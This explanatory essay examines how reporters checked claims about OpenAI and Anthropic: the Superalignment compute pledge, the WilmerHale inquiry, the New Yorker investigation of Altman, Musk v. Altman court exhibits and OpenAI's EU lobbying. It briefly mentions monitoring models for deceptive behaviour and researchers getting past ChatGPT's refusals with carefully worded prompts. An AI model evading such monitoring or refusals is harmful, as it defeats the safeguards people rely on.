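Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic a few weeks before the OpenAI dismissals, after three years of training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He announced his resignation in a thread on X in early September 2026, writing that "neither company is acting responsibly" (quoted in Nairametrics, *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’*, 2026). He said that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary.

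Coxon also told The Wall Street Journal, in an interview under his own name, that he had joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and had found its efforts sincere, but no longer thought any company could build such systems responsibly without government action or a coordinated slowdown. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who was still at Anthropic as its head of alignment science, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

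Under OpenAI's old exit agreement, posting a thread like Coxon's could have cost its author a lot of money. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic had removed them and that people who had signed one were free to criticise the company.

Coxon's case is a poor test of whether Anthropic is more tolerant than OpenAI. He resigned, so Anthropic did not have to decide whether to keep him, and he published mostly opinion and prediction. The OpenAI dispute is about information that passed between employees and outsiders. A closer comparison would be an Anthropic employee whose managers suspected him of giving an evaluator details of a model's design. Hubinger's reply is better evidence because he had a job to lose, though he too was giving an opinion.

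### Why so many sources have no name

These rules help explain why, in reporting on AI companies, people who speak under their own names have usually left and mostly offer judgments. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that people focused on the safety of AGI were being "increasingly marginalized" at OpenAI. When Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, he published a two-page, footnoted letter warning that "the world is in peril", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). Neither statement reveals a company secret, which is partly why each man could make his under his own name, and reporters can do little to check either.

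Specific facts more often come from anonymous sources. The Journal attributed its account of the friction over METR's access to "people familiar with the matter", while Korbak, who no longer had a job to protect, could describe his side openly. Current employees risk their salaries and unvested equity, whatever the terms of their eventual exit agreements. OpenAI has withdrawn the threat to the engineer's $2 million, but a colleague who still works there could be fired and successfully sued for showing a reporter the test results.

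OpenAI also used anonymity. To support its account of the dismissals, it gave NPR an internal memo by an unnamed research leader, who faced little obvious risk in agreeing with the company.

Reporters can sometimes work around exit agreements by using public information. In May 2024 Transformer took a list of ten people who had contributed to an OpenAI safety announcement five months earlier and found that only three still worked at the company. Nobody had to break an agreement for that count, but reporters still need someone to tell them why the other seven left.

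The October dismissals may make it harder to find people who will talk to outsiders. Reporters commonly advise sources to use encrypted apps and disappearing messages, and Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders cited this practice as a reason for firing them. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Wang worries that employees will now be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". This is a prediction by someone with a grievance, and a drop in the number of people who talk would be hard to measure.

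According to Casar's letter, which relied on The New York Times, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face hack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention those warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August, and members of Congress learned of them from the newspaper.

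## OpenAI's computing pledge and its unwritten inquiry, checked through insiders

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a research team with four years to work out how people could control superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than any human. The company pledged 20% of its computing power to the problem. The team's leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who ran the company's existing work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. OpenAI did not publish how much computing power the team received, so reporters asked people who had worked with the team.

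Computing power, or compute, is time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. The New Yorker later estimated that the pledge could have been worth more than $1 billion. Leike seemed pleased with it at first. He posted on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

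OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), by Leike and Sutskever, contains the pledge twice. Near the top, just after introducing the team, they wrote that OpenAI was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, they promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for work on aligning superintelligence. They called the new team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute. The second version commits the computing power to a problem, and other teams could also use it, whereas someone who read only the first would think it was going to the new team. They didn't specify in either version how much OpenAI would provide each year, or on which chips.

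### What the pledge means with 100 units

Journalists disagreed from the start about what the 20% was a share of. The South China Morning Post took it to be a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI would secure over the next four years. The Decoder took it to be a fifth of what the company had already secured, a reading that the words "to date" support. If OpenAI had 100 units in July 2023 and secured another 900 by July 2027, the pledge would amount to 180 units (a fifth of the later 900) on the South China Morning Post's reading and 20 on The Decoder's.

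According to one source in Kahn's (2024) Fortune article, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, OpenAI never told the team which schedule it had in mind for providing the computing power. It could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The table applies each schedule to 100 units and assumes that the team used its share evenly within each year.

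| Schedule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Due after ten months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 16.7 |
| 5% each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 4.2 |
| 1% each year, then the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 0.8 |

The total for 20% each year is 80 because the 100 units in that schedule are the work OpenAI's chips could do in one year, so a fifth of the chips provides 20 units every year. In the other two schedules, the 100 units are a fixed stock of chip time, of which OpenAI owed 20 in total.

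OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months. Anyone who had seen the usage figures by then could have told whether OpenAI was giving the team 20% each year, because the 16.7 units due by then would be hard to confuse with one or two. If the promise was 5% each year, a team with one unit was well behind, but OpenAI had more than three years to catch up. If OpenAI meant to provide most of the computing power in the fourth year, it owed less than one unit by May 2024, and nobody can say before July 2027 that it has broken the promise.

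### Fortune's half-dozen sources

Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike announced his resignation two days later. OpenAI told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was moving them to other work. Leike then wrote on X that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute.

In an article published on 21 May, Kahn reported that half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work had told him it never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They said that OpenAI set each team's allocation every quarter, and that the Superalignment team's was far below the promised share. Researchers could also ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for projects that came up between the quarterly meetings, but management routinely turned this team down. Bob McGrew, the vice-president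 of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions.

The team published a paper in December 2023 about using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. But one source said the shortage had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. Their silence doesn't confirm the story, but the sources had described a specific procedure and named the people who ran it, and OpenAI had the allocation records that could have disproved their account.

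The sources disagreed about when the shortage of computing power began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and then lost his influence as Altman returned. Another said the team had been short from its start in July. That account is no better for OpenAI, since it would mean the company refused the team's requests even while a co-founder with a board seat was leading it. Sutskever's loss of influence could explain the shortage only if the shortage began in November or later.

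All of the sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, or their vested equity under OpenAI's exit agreements. Readers therefore cannot tell how many had seen allocation figures rather than heard about them from colleagues. Fortune said in its headline that OpenAI "never delivered" the promised computing power. That is correct if OpenAI had promised the team 20% each year. The evidence was not detailed enough to show the same for the slower schedules, since "nothing close to 20%" could describe a team that had received either four units or half a unit.

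### OpenAI rewords the pledge

In a July 2024 letter asking OpenAI about whistleblowers, published by Senator Schatz's office, senators also cited Kahn's article. They asked whether OpenAI planned to honour the commitment and, if not, what percentage of its computing resources it was giving to safety research. Jason Kwon replied on 31 July that OpenAI would continue to uphold its promise to put 20% of its computing resources towards safety-related research over multiple years, as BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. He wrote that OpenAI had always meant the commitment for safety work across the company, not for one team, and Altman said the same on X. Kwon did not say how much OpenAI had provided so far.

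OpenAI said in the original announcement that it expected many teams to contribute, which gives him some support. But it pledged the computing power to superintelligence alignment, which is narrower than safety. It also wrote that the new team's work was "in addition to" its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and on problems such as misuse and bias. If that existing work counts as well, the pledge becomes much easier to keep. A company that already used 12 units of computing power to make ChatGPT safer would need only another eight to reach 20, and could do so without giving the Superalignment team any.

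OpenAI has since published another 20% figure, which is easy to mistake for the pledge. In August 2026 it estimated that monitoring its most capable models adds roughly 20% to the computing power used for the monitored work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* pointed out that the company did not say what share of its total computing power it monitors. If the monitored work used 10 of every 100 units of computing power, monitoring would add about two units.

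### One or two per cent

Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told The New Yorker it got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, according to an extract from the magazine's April 2026 article in Zvi's *OpenAI #16*. A researcher on the team added that most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips".

These four people may overlap with Kahn's six, because neither publication named its sources and the team had only about 25 members. The New Yorker's figure is more precise than Fortune's report but may not independently confirm it. It also can't be compared directly with the pledge, because OpenAI had pledged a share of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, while the four people estimated a share of "the company's compute", which was probably growing. If OpenAI's chips could do 300 units of work a year by 2024, then 1% to 2% would be three to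 six units, about what the team should have received each year at 5% of the July 2023 total. If OpenAI's computing power had barely grown, the estimate would mean that the team received much less than it should have.

The complaint about old chips has a similar weakness. OpenAI did not promise new chips, and a share of the compute it had "secured to date" would tend to be on older ones as time passed. Researchers still have good reason to be unhappy, since a unit of compute on a slow chip is worth less to them.

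A conversation between Leike and Murati is more damaging. According to the same extract in Zvi, when Leike complained to her about the shortage, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If OpenAI had planned to provide most of the computing power in the fourth year, Murati could have told him to wait. The story depends on somebody's memory of a private conversation, but it fits the refusals Kahn's sources described and OpenAI's decision to disband the team in its first year.

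Leike told The New Yorker that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool". He co-wrote the announcement, so he is a good witness to what OpenAI meant by it. He is also partly responsible for its vagueness, since it gave no schedule for the pledge and no way of measuring it.

OpenAI disputes the researchers' belief that it kept its better hardware for work that made money. It could settle most of the argument by publishing how many chip-hours it gave the team each quarter. On the evidence so far, the team very probably received much less than its members had reason to expect, and OpenAI's leaders did not intend to make up the difference. Former employees can't say whether OpenAI will have spent 20 units on superintelligence alignment by July 2027.

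### Eighteen months of reporting on Altman

The estimate was a small part of "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", which Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz spent 18 months reporting. They interviewed more than 100 people and spoke to Altman more than a dozen times, according to WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*. They also drew on two sets of private papers. Sutskever had assembled about 70 pages of material in 2023, including Slack messages, to persuade OpenAI's board that Altman should not run the company. Dario Amodei's notes from his time at OpenAI run to more than 200 pages, according to Tech Brew.

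Most of the evidence came from people and papers that OpenAI had not offered, so this was not access journalism. But Farrow said in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that he had spent many hours on the phone with Altman while the article was being finished, and had left out some material when Altman persuaded him that it was sensational. Altman also conceded that a tendency to please people and avoid conflict had caused him problems, particularly earlier in his career. Most of the other sources were afraid to be quoted when the reporting began, but many spoke openly by the end.

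Farrow and Marantz say they found no single piece of decisive evidence. Sutskever's list of Altman's alleged habits begins with "Lying", but most of the incidents behind it are small, such as offering two people the same job or telling people different things about who would appear in a broadcast. Others are more serious, such as misleading colleagues about safety requirements. The reporters argue that the incidents matter because there are so many of them.

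That is a reasonable way to judge whether someone is honest, but its reliability depends on who chose the examples. Sutskever was collecting material to get Altman dismissed, so he had no reason to include occasions when Altman told an awkward truth. A few of the incidents are also too minor to show much about Altman's honesty. Farrow told WNYC Studios that colleagues remembered Altman apparently claiming to be a champion ping-pong player, then turning out to be one of the worst in the office. Altman said it was probably a joke.

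Readers cannot judge the selection themselves. Zvi, who found the article mostly fair, regretted that Sutskever's memos were not available in full.

### The inquiry without a report

The board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid", and agreed to rehire him four days later. Farrow told The Verge that the board members who left had demanded an investigation as a condition of leaving. OpenAI (2023) announced that two directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, would oversee the investigation and had chosen the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. Farrow says Altman had helped install both directors.

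On 8 March 2024 OpenAI announced that WilmerHale had finished its review, after dozens of interviews and more than 30,000 documents. In a short summary of the firm's findings, Taylor and Summers's committee attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board. WilmerHale found that the board acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors and customers. The new board expressed its full confidence in Altman and gave him back his board seat.

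Much of the public could easily have assumed that a longer document existed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) reported that Altman had been cleared "according to a report". Gerut's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) correctly called the released text a summary but presented its conclusions as WilmerHale's own public statement. The committee that had hired the firm released the summary, so readers got the client's account of what its lawyers had found.

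Two years later Farrow and Marantz reported that WilmerHale had never produced a written report. It had delivered its findings in oral briefings, and the public received only what Farrow described to The Verge as an 800-word press release. He contrasted this with WilmerHale's investigations of the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, which ran to hundreds of published pages. Many current and former OpenAI employees told the reporters they were shocked by how little the company had disclosed.

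OpenAI had said that WilmerHale "briefed the Special Committee several times" and had not claimed that there was a written report. Its 2024 announcement is therefore consistent with Farrow and Marantz's finding that no report was written. The announcement is much harder to check, however, because there is no report for journalists to obtain or for directors who join later to read.

The lack of a written report matters most for the finding about safety. Tech Brew reported that the allegations against Altman included deceiving board members about safety protocols, but the committee wrote in its summary that the dismissal had nothing to do with concerns about product safety. Both could be accurate if the old board objected to being deceived but did not think any particular product was dangerous. A written report would have shown whether WilmerHale drew that distinction, and on what evidence,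 or whether the committee introduced it when condensing the findings.

Altman told Farrow and Marantz that he believed everyone who joined the board after his return had received the oral briefings. "That's an absolute, outright lie," a person with direct knowledge told them. Farrow later acknowledged that Altman might have been misinformed, which is fairer than calling his statement a lie when nobody has shown what he knew. The disagreement should be easy to resolve, because Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo joined the board on the day OpenAI announced the findings, and each knows whether she was briefed.

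Some board members told the reporters that OpenAI might need another investigation. Farrow told The Verge that if OpenAI sold shares to the public, its shareholders could use Delaware company law to demand the underlying documents. The 30,000 documents that WilmerHale reviewed would be more useful to shareholders than the summary, but they would still have no record of how the lawyers weighed the evidence.

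### "That's not, like, a thing"

Farrow and Marantz asked to interview OpenAI researchers who worked on existential safety, which they explained to readers as work on the kind of disaster that Altman had once called "lights-out for all of us". The company's representative seemed confused and asked what they meant by the term. He said, "That's not, like, a thing."

The reporters heard this answer themselves, so there is little doubt about its wording, but its meaning is less certain. Zvi, who is usually severe about OpenAI, had some sympathy for the representative because "existential safety" is not a standard term. A company may employ people to study the subject under another name even if its press officer doesn't recognise the phrase. But the idea should have been familiar, since OpenAI had warned of "human extinction" when it announced the Superalignment team.

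An OpenAI researcher who posts online as roon objected that the alignment team still exists and is one of the company's largest research programmes, with some of the most computing power, though like Kwon he gave no figure. In posts that Zvi reproduces, he said he was on the team and that it did the same sort of work as Superalignment, such as looking for deceptive behaviour in models and supervising their written reasoning. He is in a position to know, but he also has an interest in defending his team.

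Altman could have corrected the impression himself. When the reporters pressed him for specifics, he said that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". An interview with roon's colleagues would have served the company better than either answer, and let the reporters compare what they heard with the complaints of people who had left.

### Documents, memories and rivals

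The article's main findings rest on very different kinds of evidence, and Altman or OpenAI disputes several of them.

| Finding | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The Superalignment team got 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute | Estimates by four people | OpenAI denies reserving its better hardware for profitable work |
| WilmerHale wrote no report | Reporters' sources, and a public record that contains only a summary | Altman spoke of oral briefings and said new directors had received them |
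| Altman agreed to resign as chief executive if Brockman and Sutskever both asked | Confirmation by all three men | Altman disputes the description, and Brockman calls the pact informal |
| Altman denied that a contract let Microsoft block mergers, until Amodei read him the clause | Amodei's account | Altman does not remember this |
| Executives considered making countries bid against each other for advanced AI | People involved, and documents from the time | Brockman says he was not serious |
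| A director's vote against OpenAI's for-profit conversion went into the minutes as an abstention | Notes from the time | OpenAI produced the minutes and says several employees recall an abstention |

The pact about Altman's resignation is among the best supported, even though it was informal. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all agree that it existed, even though they later took different sides in the fight over the company. They disagree about what to call it and why Altman offered it.

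Amodei's notes are good evidence of what he thought at the time, because he could not have adjusted them to suit later events if he wrote them when he says he did. But they give only his side of each conversation. He recorded, for example, that Altman accused him and his sister Daniela of plotting a coup. A person briefed on the exchange said that moments later Altman denied having made the accusation, and Altman recalls accusing them only of "political behavior". The notes can't show who is right, because Amodei might have misheard Altman or exaggerated what he said.

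Both sides have documents in the dispute over how Holden Karnofsky, a director and Amodei's brother-in-law, voted on the new structure. According to notes from the time, he voted against it, and a lawyer for the board then warned that his dissent might prompt someone to investigate the structure. OpenAI responded with the official minutes, which record an abstention. But the minutes cannot settle the dispute, because the charge is that they are wrong. The employees who remember an abstention are more useful to OpenAI than the minutes.

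Several of the most important witnesses now compete with OpenAI. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) noted that Sutskever and Amodei both left to found their own AI companies. Murati also founded one, and Leike joined Anthropic. All of them could gain if customers, investors or researchers lost faith in Altman.

Sutskever assembled his memos while he was still OpenAI's chief scientist, and Amodei wrote his notes before Anthropic existed, so neither man was running a rival at the time. But both were in conflict with Altman, which gave them a reason to record the worst about him. Interviews from 2024 onwards need more caution, because by then the witnesses had a business interest as well as the old quarrel.

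Repetition can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Sutskever's remark that Altman should not have his "finger on the button" for AGI appears in The New Yorker, but Fortune (2025) had already quoted it from an article by Karen Hao in The Atlantic. Readers cannot tell whether The New Yorker and The Atlantic got the remark from the same person or from two people who heard him say it.

Farrow and Marantz also spent months investigating damaging stories about Altman's private life. They found no evidence that the stories were true, and said so in the article. Many people in Silicon Valley had told them these stories, often as common knowledge. Farrow received close to a dozen calls on the subject from officials, investors and rivals. He told WNYC Studios that the reporters had dossiers from intermediaries for Elon Musk, some of whom Musk had paid.

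A claim about Altman can therefore be false even if a hundred people repeat it. The complaints about his honesty are better founded because many came from people describing what he had said to them at work, and some of those people had little to gain, including investors who had helped bring him back in 2023 and would lose money if OpenAI failed. One investor told Farrow that the trait now seemed permanent.

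The magazine and Farrow had interests of their own. David Remnick, The New Yorker's editor, said on the WNYC Studios programme that the magazine's owner, Condé Nast, has a deal with OpenAI. Farrow told The Verge that he is one of the authors who sued Anthropic over its use of their books. If these ties had any influence, the first would have favoured OpenAI and the second would have made Farrow less willing to side with Amodei.

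## OpenAI's private emails and lobbying papers

Farrow and Marantz read Sutskever's memos about Altman, but readers of The New Yorker had no access to them. Outsiders can often read papers once they are in a court file or a government archive. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public emails in which the founders discussed what "open" meant. A request to the European Commission led to the release of a paper in which OpenAI asked for lighter regulation, eight months before Altman, speaking in the US Senate, called for regulation.

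### How a private document becomes an exhibit

Most documents and testimony that the two sides in an American lawsuit obtain from each other in discovery never become public. The sides usually agree on a protective order that lets each mark its papers as confidential, which bars the opposing lawyers from giving them to reporters. A document normally becomes public only when one side attaches it to a filing, or shows it to the jury, as an exhibit.

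A company can still ask the judge to seal an exhibit. Federal courts in California generally require compelling reasons before they seal evidence that bears on the outcome of a case. A trade secret may qualify, but embarrassment alone does not. The parties also negotiate some of the secrecy themselves. In *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the judge gave the parties guidance for their talks about Microsoft's proprietary documents and told them to report back. Neither side in such talks represents the public, though a news organisation can ask the judge to unseal a document.

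A reporter who wants the file needs the case number, which Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al* (2024) gives as 4:24-cv-04722. With it she can open the docket, a dated list of every filing, on PACER, the federal courts' online system. PACER charges ten cents a page, up to $3 for most documents. CourtListener, a free archive, has copies of many filings that other people have already bought. During the trial, The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* listed exhibits as they came out.

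Testimony is more reliable than an interview because witnesses who lie under oath about something important commit a crime, and the opposing lawyer can confront them with documents. But a lawyer's questions are not testimony, as the judge in Musk's case told the jury. Reporters need to remember this too, because the most quotable accusations are often in the questions.

### The email of January 2016

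Musk first sued OpenAI in early 2024, complaining that it had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, as Fortune (2024) reported. On 5 March OpenAI (2024) answered with a blog post that included some of the founders' emails. It chose to publish them, without a court order, because it thought they would help its case.

The most important email is one that Ilya Sutskever sent to Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman on 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch. It discussed an article about a "hard takeoff", a scenario in which an AI system becomes far more capable very quickly. Sutskever argued that if a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would make it easier for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build an unsafe one. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that "open" meant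 everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied, "Yup".

In the text of its post, OpenAI ended the quotation there with an ellipsis. VentureBeat printed the rest of Sutskever's sentence, in which he added in brackets that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes".

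OpenAI's public statements gave a different impression. When it made its founding promise to publish, it did not suggest that publishing might be temporary or would help with hiring. Its early "About" page allowed for some secrecy on safety grounds, but the 2018 Charter, released more than two years after Sutskever's email, was its first public statement that it expected to publish less.

The email can be read in OpenAI's favour, as evidence that the founders planned from the start to share less and had a safety reason for doing so. Sutskever wrote it three and a half years before Microsoft invested, which counts against the simple account that OpenAI was open until it needed money. The email also weakens the position of Musk, who agreed to the plan in one word and later sued over the result.

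The less favourable reading depends on the words in brackets. The researchers OpenAI hoped to hire cared a great deal about being able to publish, and they saw the announcement but not the email. A researcher who left Google in 2016 because OpenAI encouraged publication did not know that its chief scientist saw full openness as a strategy for the short and possibly medium term.

The message is consistent with both readings. It doesn't contradict the exact words of the founding promise, since a company can encourage publication now and stop later. But it shows that at least two founders privately expected a change that the public had not heard about. It can't explain why OpenAI withheld any particular piece of research in later years. To learn that, outsiders would need emails from the time of each decision.

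### What the trial added about openness

Musk dropped his first lawsuit and filed another in federal court that August. The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. It mainly concerned whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding as a charity, but several witnesses also had to explain what "open" had meant.

According to Robertson's live coverage in The Verge, Musk testified that he had favoured the name OpenAI because "open" stood for open source, meaning code released for anyone to use. That testimony is hard to reconcile with his "Yup" to Sutskever. He might have wanted open-source software in the early years and accepted secrecy for later, but that would make his position in 2016 close to Sutskever's.

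KTVU's live blog from the courthouse, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, reported Musk's claim that OpenAI had violated its open-source mission. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told jurors in his opening statement that there was no record of a promise to Musk to open-source everything, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In the document it filed in Delaware in 2015 to create the non-profit, OpenAI wrote that it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". This gives Musk a written commitment to cite, but the words "seek to" and "when applicable" would make it hard to prove that OpenAI had broken it.

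OpenAI later removed the commitment. According to KTVU's blog, Altman said that OpenAI publicly removed the open-source language in 2022 to avoid speeding up its competitors. This bears on whether OpenAI kept research to itself for safety, as it had said in its Charter, or for advantage, a question Hao's visit could not answer. But a safety researcher might also want to avoid speeding up competitors, and the blog only paraphrases Altman, so the official transcript would be worth buying.

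The transcript would also help clarify Brockman's testimony. KTVU reported that OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether OpenAI had open-sourced any of its technology while Musk was there, and that he answered "No". But OpenAI released Gym, an open-source toolkit for training and comparing AI agents, in 2016, and Musk stayed until February 2018. Brockman may have understood "technology" to mean AI models.

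Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered in an internal email of 7 March 2018, now a court exhibit, whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for-profit thing on its back". GeekWire, which followed the hearing on the court's audio stream, reports that Scott played down the email when he testified. He said he had been asking whether OpenAI was in a position to pursue the plans it was pitching, and that the donor he had in mind was his friend Reid Hoffman, who later invested in the for-profit arm.

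Scott also testified that when he wrote the email he did not know whether OpenAI was releasing its technology as open source. Musk's lawyer then showed him an earlier email in which Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, had written that OpenAI was sharing its work openly, "per their basic tenet". Scott confirmed that he had received it. A reporter interviewing Scott would probably have had to accept his first answer. Both emails show that well-informed people at another company regarded openness as one of OpenAI's principles, though neither is evidence of what OpenAI promised its donors. They also show that OpenAI was discussing commercial plans with Microsoft a year before it announced its for-profit arm.

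### What the trial added about candour

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo spent much of his cross-examination on whether Altman tells the truth. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Molo cited testimony from Mira Murati, Sutskever and the former director Helen Toner. Altman testified that he believed he was completely trustworthy. He acknowledged a breakdown of trust with the board that dismissed him in 2023, but said he had not been trying to deceive it.

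Most of these complaints had already appeared in The New Yorker and in Sutskever's memos. In a more informative exhibit, from September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever told Altman they did not trust his judgments during the negotiations over OpenAI's structure, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also asked how it affected his political goals. Altman testified that he had been thinking of running for governor of California, according to Local News Matters (2026).

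Several of the magazine's witnesses now run competitors, but neither of the men who wrote this exhibit had a rival company in 2017, and Brockman is still OpenAI's president and testified in its defence. The exhibit is therefore good evidence that two of Altman's closest colleagues had doubts about him six years before the board did. But they wrote it during an argument over who should be in charge, and they asked about his motives rather than accusing him of lying.

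Exhibit 158, an email from the same month, is weaker. In it, Altman assured Musk that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure". Musk testified that he kept giving money because of such commitments. But Altman was describing his own enthusiasm, not making a promise about the future, and he and Musk were discussing a for-profit version of OpenAI at the time.

Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) observed two weeks into the trial that neither side had produced a conclusive document. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, said the outcome depended on whom the jurors believed.

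### A verdict about dates

On 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, so they did not have to say whose account of OpenAI's founding they believed. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported.

One of the posts lawyers used against Musk on this point was about openness. In September 2020, after OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to its GPT-3 model, he wrote on Twitter that this seemed "like the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. The Mendocino Voice describes a lawyer asking him about the post in court. If he believed what he wrote in 2020, he had a reason to sue years before he did.

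NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* later misleadingly summarised the verdict as a rejection of the claim that Altman and others had betrayed OpenAI's founding principles. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a legal commentary in Chinese, explains that under the verdict form, jurors had to stop if they found that the claims were filed too late. They therefore never reached the question of betrayal, and OpenAI's win doesn't prove that it kept its promises.

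Musk said he would appeal. According to Fortune (2026), Gonzalez Rogers suggested he would struggle, because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. Musk asked her for an early final judgment on these claims, since a party normally cannot appeal until the whole case is over. By mid-August she had not granted one and he had not filed a notice of appeal. His competition claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending, and a mediator she appointed in July was trying to settle the whole dispute in confidential talks.

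### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

Public-records laws let people request documents without a lawsuit. Under EU law, anyone who lives in the EU can ask the European Commission for a document. The Commission normally has 15 working days to answer. It may withhold passages to protect a company's commercial interests or a decision officials have not yet made.

Perrigo (2023) used such requests to report *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* for Time magazine. Altman was then touring world capitals and calling for global regulation of AI. In May 2023 he had told the US Senate that a government agency should license the most powerful systems. Perrigo compared these appeals with what OpenAI had told European officials about the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, while they were drafting it.

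Perrigo's main document was a seven-page white paper that OpenAI sent to officials in September 2022. In it, OpenAI was chiefly concerned with the Act's "high risk" category, which brings strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself, though customers could use it in high-risk ways. Perrigo wrote that several of OpenAI's proposals were in the "final text", meaning the version that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023. The EU adopted the law in 2024, after further negotiation.

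| OpenAI's request, 2022 | Parliament's version, June 2023 | Law adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Do not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | No such default, but separate duties for "foundation models" | No such default, but separate duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most powerful |
| Drop an amendment making systems high-risk if their output could pass as human work | Amendment left out | Left out, but providers must mark AI-generated content |
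| Exempt minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions | Exemption for systems with no material effect on decisions | Similar exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks |

OpenAI also wanted to update its systems quickly for safety reasons without waiting for officials to assess the changes. The adopted law lets providers make changes they planned in advance, but the Commission's first draft already allowed this, so OpenAI apparently gained little on this point.

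Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo, "They got what they asked for." OpenAI did get the changes it wanted, but the papers can't show that it caused them. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes, and Parliament might have made them without hearing from OpenAI.

The charge of hypocrisy also needs qualifying, because Altman was asking for licences for the most powerful future systems, while the white paper concerned GPT-3, a model from 2020. A person could consistently want strict rules for those systems and light ones for GPT-3. Altman had also criticised the Act openly by the time the article appeared, telling reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, made a stronger objection. He said OpenAI boasted to officials about its safety measures but refused when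 someone proposed making them a legal minimum.

OpenAI did not dispute the document. A spokesperson said that the company had provided it at policymakers' request, that the Act had changed a great deal since then, and that OpenAI supported the EU's goal of safe AI. The company also told Time that it had backed the separate category for foundation models.

Time published the white paper in full, so readers can judge whether "water down" is a fair description. The records also help people check smaller claims. According to the Commission's notes of a March 2023 meeting, OpenAI told officials that it could adjust an AI's instructions so that it refused to explain how to make dangerous substances. Perrigo pointed out that researchers had already got around such refusals with carefully worded prompts. Once the notes were public, anyone with a ChatGPT account could test the claim OpenAI had made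 in a closed meeting.

### Meta's pirated books

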